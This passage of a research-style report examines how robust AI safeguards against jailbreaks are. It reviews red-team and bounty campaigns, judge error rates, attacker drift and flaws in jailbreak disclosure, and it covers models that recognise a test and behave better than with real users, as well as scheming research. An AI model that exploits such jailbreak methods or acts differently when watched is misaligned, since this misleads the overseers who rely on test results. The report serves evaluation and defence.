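Other testers had mixed results:

- The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew out answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one.
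- Trajectory Labs, attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. It then spent about five more days on the institute's automated technique without finding a universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs failed to get ransomware in about 20 hours of attempts.

Whether the institute's jailbreak counts as universal depends on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for a technique that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, including long ones. The institute's early result might have counted as universal in a test limited to single questions. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's broader statement that thousands of hours of testing, including the institute's, had found no universal jailbreak. Readers of that statement could easily miss that the institute had made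 substantial progress.

The best evidence in the system card comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, because Anthropic ran it on several models. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation or start again. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Its success with the older models means that its failures with Fable 5 can't be due only to a weak attacker. Lack of ability doesn't explain them either, because Anthropic chose tasks that older, less capable models could usually complete. The comparison supports the claim that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were much stronger than its predecessors', but not that they were robust.

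### Later claims of jailbreaks

Soon after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that it had been jailbroken. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had bypassed the model's conversational refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

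Anthropic's distinction is reasonable, because a layered system can lose one layer and still prevent serious harm. But trained refusals are also a safeguard, so getting past them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if a minor one. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and outsiders can't tell from a screenshot which model wrote an answer.

Amazon made the next claim, which led to the June suspension. Anthropic also classed that jailbreak as minor. On 30 June, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor and that nobody had yet found a universal one. These claims therefore don't contradict the bounty's result, but they show that finding no universal jailbreak is a much weaker result than finding no jailbreak at all.

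For Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" refers to the top level of its draft severity scale, the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks at the level below. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier statement, since a jailbreak could be universal without being critical.

A lack of public reports is also weak evidence of robustness, because many jailbreakers can't publish what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how OpenAI and Anthropic bind participants to secrecy in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons. Developers also grade the reports themselves, and a low grade spares them embarrassment. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no secrecy agreement and lets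 participants publish after coordinating the timing. A lack of public reports is therefore somewhat stronger evidence for Fable 5's cyber safeguards than for its biology safeguards.

Some reports may never reach anyone who could act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

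### Universal jailbreaks in four frontier models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The figures come from FAR.AI's leaderboard study, in which Timm and colleagues tried random and expert-guided combinations of known techniques. They found between 18 and 385 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the model and the search, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

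Each combination had to pass three rounds. In the first, the researchers tried it on eight harmful requests in each of the five areas, and it had to succeed on at least half of an area's requests to continue there. The second round used 24 requests and the same standard. In the third, it had to succeed on at least 75% of 72 requests. Some jailbreaks that worked may have dropped out, partly because the automated judges missed some successes.

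So many combinations worked that an attacker needs neither luck nor originality to break these two models. But the counts don't mean that Grok has hundreds of separate weaknesses. Many combinations share components, and the expert's attacks mostly did well in the same areas as the random ones, so one good fix might stop dozens of them.

The zero success counts are harder to interpret. The 1,000 random attacks were drawn independently from more than 100 million possible combinations. Since none succeeded, the upper bound on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks is about 0.3%, so there could still be roughly 300,000 in that space, or none. The expert's 500 attacks add some reassurance, but one person designed them all and didn't tailor them to any model.

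The study also deliberately left out adaptive attacks, so the third premise was false, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed even though other testers broke it. Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard that a secure model should pass but an insecure one might pass too.

### A bounded claim

An unsuccessful campaign can support a claim that names the attackers, their budget, their access, the date and the harms they tried to cause. For the private competition on Fable 5, the claim would look like this:

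| Part of the claim | What the competition supports |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Red-teamers who passed Anthropic's verification |
| Budget | 2,000 submissions over a short period |
| Access | Custom system prompts and help from other models, but no API and no rewinding |
| Date | The safeguards as they stood in early June 2026 |
| Harms | A set of cyberattack tasks |
| Result | No successful jailbreak |

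The date of a test matters because safeguards and attacks both keep changing. Anthropic added a classifier later in June, which probably strengthened the cyber safeguards, but a test of the earlier version can't confirm that. A system that stays the same can also become easier to break as attackers develop new techniques.

Anthropic made one such bounded prediction in the system card, that its classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Unlike a claim of robustness, this prediction can be proven wrong. Experts would refute it by finding a universal jailbreak after one day of work, but not by finding one after a month.

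The shop's supplier could similarly report that ten professional testers, each working forty hours over one week and using only the public chat window, failed to get a discount or an undeserved refund from the version released on 3 November. The owner could then see that nobody tried to obtain other customers' addresses, and that nobody came back a second week to use what the assistant remembered from the first.

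## Whether robustness scores can be trusted and compared

The shop's supplier can accurately report that ten testers failed to get a discount only if someone judged their conversations correctly. The judge, the attacker and the people who decide what to publish can all introduce errors into a robustness score. Two scores with the same name may also measure different things.

### Errors by the judge

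In *ADVERSA* (March 2026), the independent researcher Harry Owiredu-Ashley used three AI judges at once to see how far they agreed. An attacker model pursued five forbidden aims, such as a phishing email and a fake academic abstract, against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models judged every reply, scoring it from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete help). A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave it 4 or more.

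Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, and the judges were unanimous about all four. They disagreed mostly over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the number of jailbreaks. In several other rounds, though, one judge alone would have reached a different verdict from the panel. The study compared the judges only with each other, so a mistake that all three shared would have gone undetected. Each model also judged its own replies, and 15 conversations are too few to tell whether it was lenient toward them.

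Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low attack success rate. Suppose customers make 10,000 attempts to get a discount from the shop's assistant and 100 succeed, a true rate of 1%. The judge catches 90% of the real discounts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other replies, perhaps because the assistant calculated the half-price total but refused to charge it. The judge flags 90 real failures and 495 false ones, so the supplier reports a rate of 5.85%.

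If the supplier then cuts the true failure rate to 0.2%, the judge flags 18 real failures and 499 false ones, for a measured rate of 5.17%. The assistant now fails one-fifth as often, but its score has barely changed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

reported rate = c · s + f · (1 − s)

Here *s* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. A tester who knows *c* and *f* can solve for *s*, but when *s* is small, a slight error in *f* can change the answer a lot. If the shop's judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks but the tester believes it flags 4%, the corrected rate comes out at 2.2% instead of 1%. Having people read all 585 flagged replies would be safer. The human check in Biroli's study rejected most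 of one judge's flags, which shows that the problem occurs in practice.

A judge's errors can also make two equally robust systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. On the first system, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. In practice, researchers found that their judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1, now an old model, for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Testers should therefore report the judge's error rates separately for each system.

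### Attackers that stop attacking

In preliminary 30-turn runs in *ADVERSA*, the attacker model stopped pursuing its goal after about turn 15 and began to copy the target model's helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. A tester who read only the target's replies would have counted those last fifteen turns as successful resistance, even though the attack had stopped. A long automated test may therefore understate the risk from a person who keeps pursuing the goal.

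Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to mirror the target's tone. The attacker still refused three times to write an attack, always in conversations with Gemini. The average conversation length implies about 41 rounds against Gemini, so few were lost to refusals. An ordinary model used as the attacker can refuse much more often. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

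In the conversations without a jailbreak, the models refused more firmly in the later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that they may have detected the persistent attempt, but a weakening attacker would produce the same pattern. This attacker had trained only on single messages, so it may well have weakened. Testers can separate the two explanations by also scoring the attacker's messages, as Salmani and Lewis did. If the attacker stops trying at turn 15, a survival analysis should treat the conversation as censored there instead of counting it as 30 turns survived.

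### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% on the old drug are alive after three, nobody can conclude that the new drug is better. They argue that researchers often compare jailbreaks this way.

One of their cases, an older study, reported an 89% success rate for its new attack on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new attack generated 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and an automated scorer picked the best. The established attack generated only one reply per request. Even if each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the extra tries alone could have produced a large gap.

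The researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to a small Llama 2 model. They set the model's randomness high and asked for 50 replies to each request. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge. Much of that method's score may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

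The requests can also be a poor measure of safety. Ten of the 160 were supposed to break providers' rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's. Another request, in the adult category, was for tips on using dating apps, so a system that answers it gets a worse score for doing something harmless.

Two success rates are comparable only if the tests match in at least five respects. The table uses results from earlier sections to show how much a change in each can affect the success rate.

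| What must match | What changed | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | GPT-4.1-mini: all medical questions, then only requests for a diagnosis | 34.8%, 69.7% |
| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.5: one prompt injection, then up to 100 | 4.7%, 63% |
| Turns | GPT-4.1-mini: first reply, then second | 34.8%, 77.7% |
| Success rule | GPT-5: original judge, then three judges who must agree | 71.1%, 12.0% |
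| System version | GPT-5.6: original safeguards, then added defences | 10.0%, 0% |

Comparing systems on exactly the same messages can be unfair. If testers develop their attacks against one supplier's filter and replay them against another's, the second filter will probably look stronger than it is. It is fairer to set both systems to the same false-refusal rate, give equally skilled attackers the same budget against each, and let the attackers adapt to the system they are testing.

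### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than it does with real users. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation's joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

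That work was part of research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It doesn't show how much recognizing a test changes a model's response to a persistent customer or a user in crisis. A model that suspects a test might refuse more often, or it might help more readily because it treats the danger as imaginary.

Simulated users seem especially easy to recognise, since a model playing a patient may write more neatly than a distressed person and stay on the subject more consistently. If a chatbot gave safe replies to 95% of simulated patients but only 80% of real ones, an operator who relied on the simulation would underestimate the rate of unsafe replies by a factor of four. Testers can look for a gap like this by replaying real conversations on the same subjects, as *DelusionEval* does with chat logs. A gap wouldn't prove that the chatbot had recognised the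 test, because real users also say things that simulated ones don't, but it would show that the simulated score was unreliable.

### Reporting and grading failures

Many jailbreaks never enter the public record, partly because some people who find one have nowhere to report it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points people to the feedback tools in its products, such as a thumbs-down button. Those tools let a researcher flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. Probing a model for harmful answers can also break its usage rules, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may take a legal risk.

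Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks can't see the grading rules. Anthropic's secrecy terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Developers may have a further reason to ignore unsolicited reports, because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence.

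Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker could use a published jailbreak to get help with a weapon before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participants keep prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix. They would also let participants warn governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, an independent clearing house would grade reports and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Software security has had a similar body since 1988.

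Both writers have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper is the researcher whose report to xAI got only an automated reply. But their argument about grading doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. If the developer decides which reports are serious and which ones the public may see, the published record will tend to make its systems look more robust than they are.

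### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

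Anthropic had broader redaction rights over a METR report published three weeks later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but a report on safeguards under the same terms would also leave readers to take much of the conclusion on trust.

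OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes the company's agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

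These arrangements may do little to check safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's summary of what the evaluators will examine includes "safeguards" but doesn't specify whether this means safeguards against users. Two of the evaluators have described projects about the models' own conduct. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project is designed to show whether a persistent user can get past a safety classifier.

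Anthropic staff are supposed to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, so that team also seems to focus on the model's conduct. Anthropic names another evaluator, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose work seems more likely to cover misuse.

Outside tests of misuse safeguards still depend heavily on bounties, security firms and government institutes, and developers can refuse to take part. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*,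 2026).

### From red-team effort to expected harm

Even an accurate score doesn't tell a developer whether a system is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a joint work of the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and others, sketch one for a hypothetical developer. The developer worries that novices will use its assistant to cause large-scale harm, and proceeds as follows:

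1. Experts choose harmful requests that represent one route to the harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how long this takes. It doesn't ban their accounts, but adds the time that a ban would have cost them.
3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they will spend on it and how much damage each success causes.
4. Experts estimate the chance of success after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version of it.
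5. The developer adds the time needed for jailbreaking. If 30 days of work with the unguarded assistant would require another 30 days of jailbreaking, a guarded attacker needs 60 days to have the same chance of success.
6. The developer calculates the expected harm with the guarded assistant and subtracts the harm expected with no assistant. If the difference is above a limit set in advance, it doesn't release the system.

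The expected harm in a year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success.

Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt. Half will spend 30 days on it and half will spend 90, and jailbreaking doubles the time the work takes.

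| Assistant | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 1.5 |
| Unguarded | 4% | 10% | 7 |
| Guarded | 2% | 5% | 3.5 |

The unguarded assistant adds 5.5 successes a year and the guarded one adds 2. If each success causes £10 million of damage, releasing the guarded assistant adds £20 million of expected harm a year.

The third and fourth steps of the chain are the weakest because the developer has to rely on expert judgement about people. Testers can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but they can't observe how many people would attempt a rare catastrophe or when they would give up. If 200 people make an attempt instead of 100, the expected harm doubles, however careful the red-teaming was. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn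 that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

A shared jailbreak is another weak point, because it can reduce the time needed to jailbreak the system to almost nothing for everyone at once. The developer in the example therefore keeps red-teaming after release and commits to fixing or restricting the system within a month. In a simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. That result depends on illustrative inputs and assumes a harm that takes attackers weeks or months of work. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that take less time as an open problem.

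The argument also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2025, the researchers supported this partly by saying that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need to check that again for each new model.

This method would not work for users in crisis. It relies on attackers being put off by the time an attack takes, but a lonely person may want the conversation to last for hours.

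### A checklist for robustness claims

1. Which version of the system did the testers attack, when, and with which safeguards switched on?
2. Which harms did they try to cause, and did they include users in crisis?
3. How skilled were the attackers, how many turns and attempts did they have, and could they adapt?
4. If a model played the user, did it keep pursuing its aim to the end?
5. What counted as a failure, and how often does the judge make mistakes on this system's replies?
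6. How many legitimate requests does the system block at the same settings?
7. If the claim compares two systems, did both face the same harms, budget and success rule?
8. If the claim is that attacks improved the system, did it beat a copy updated without attack data on held-out attacks?
9. Who graded the results, and what could the developer stop them from publishing?
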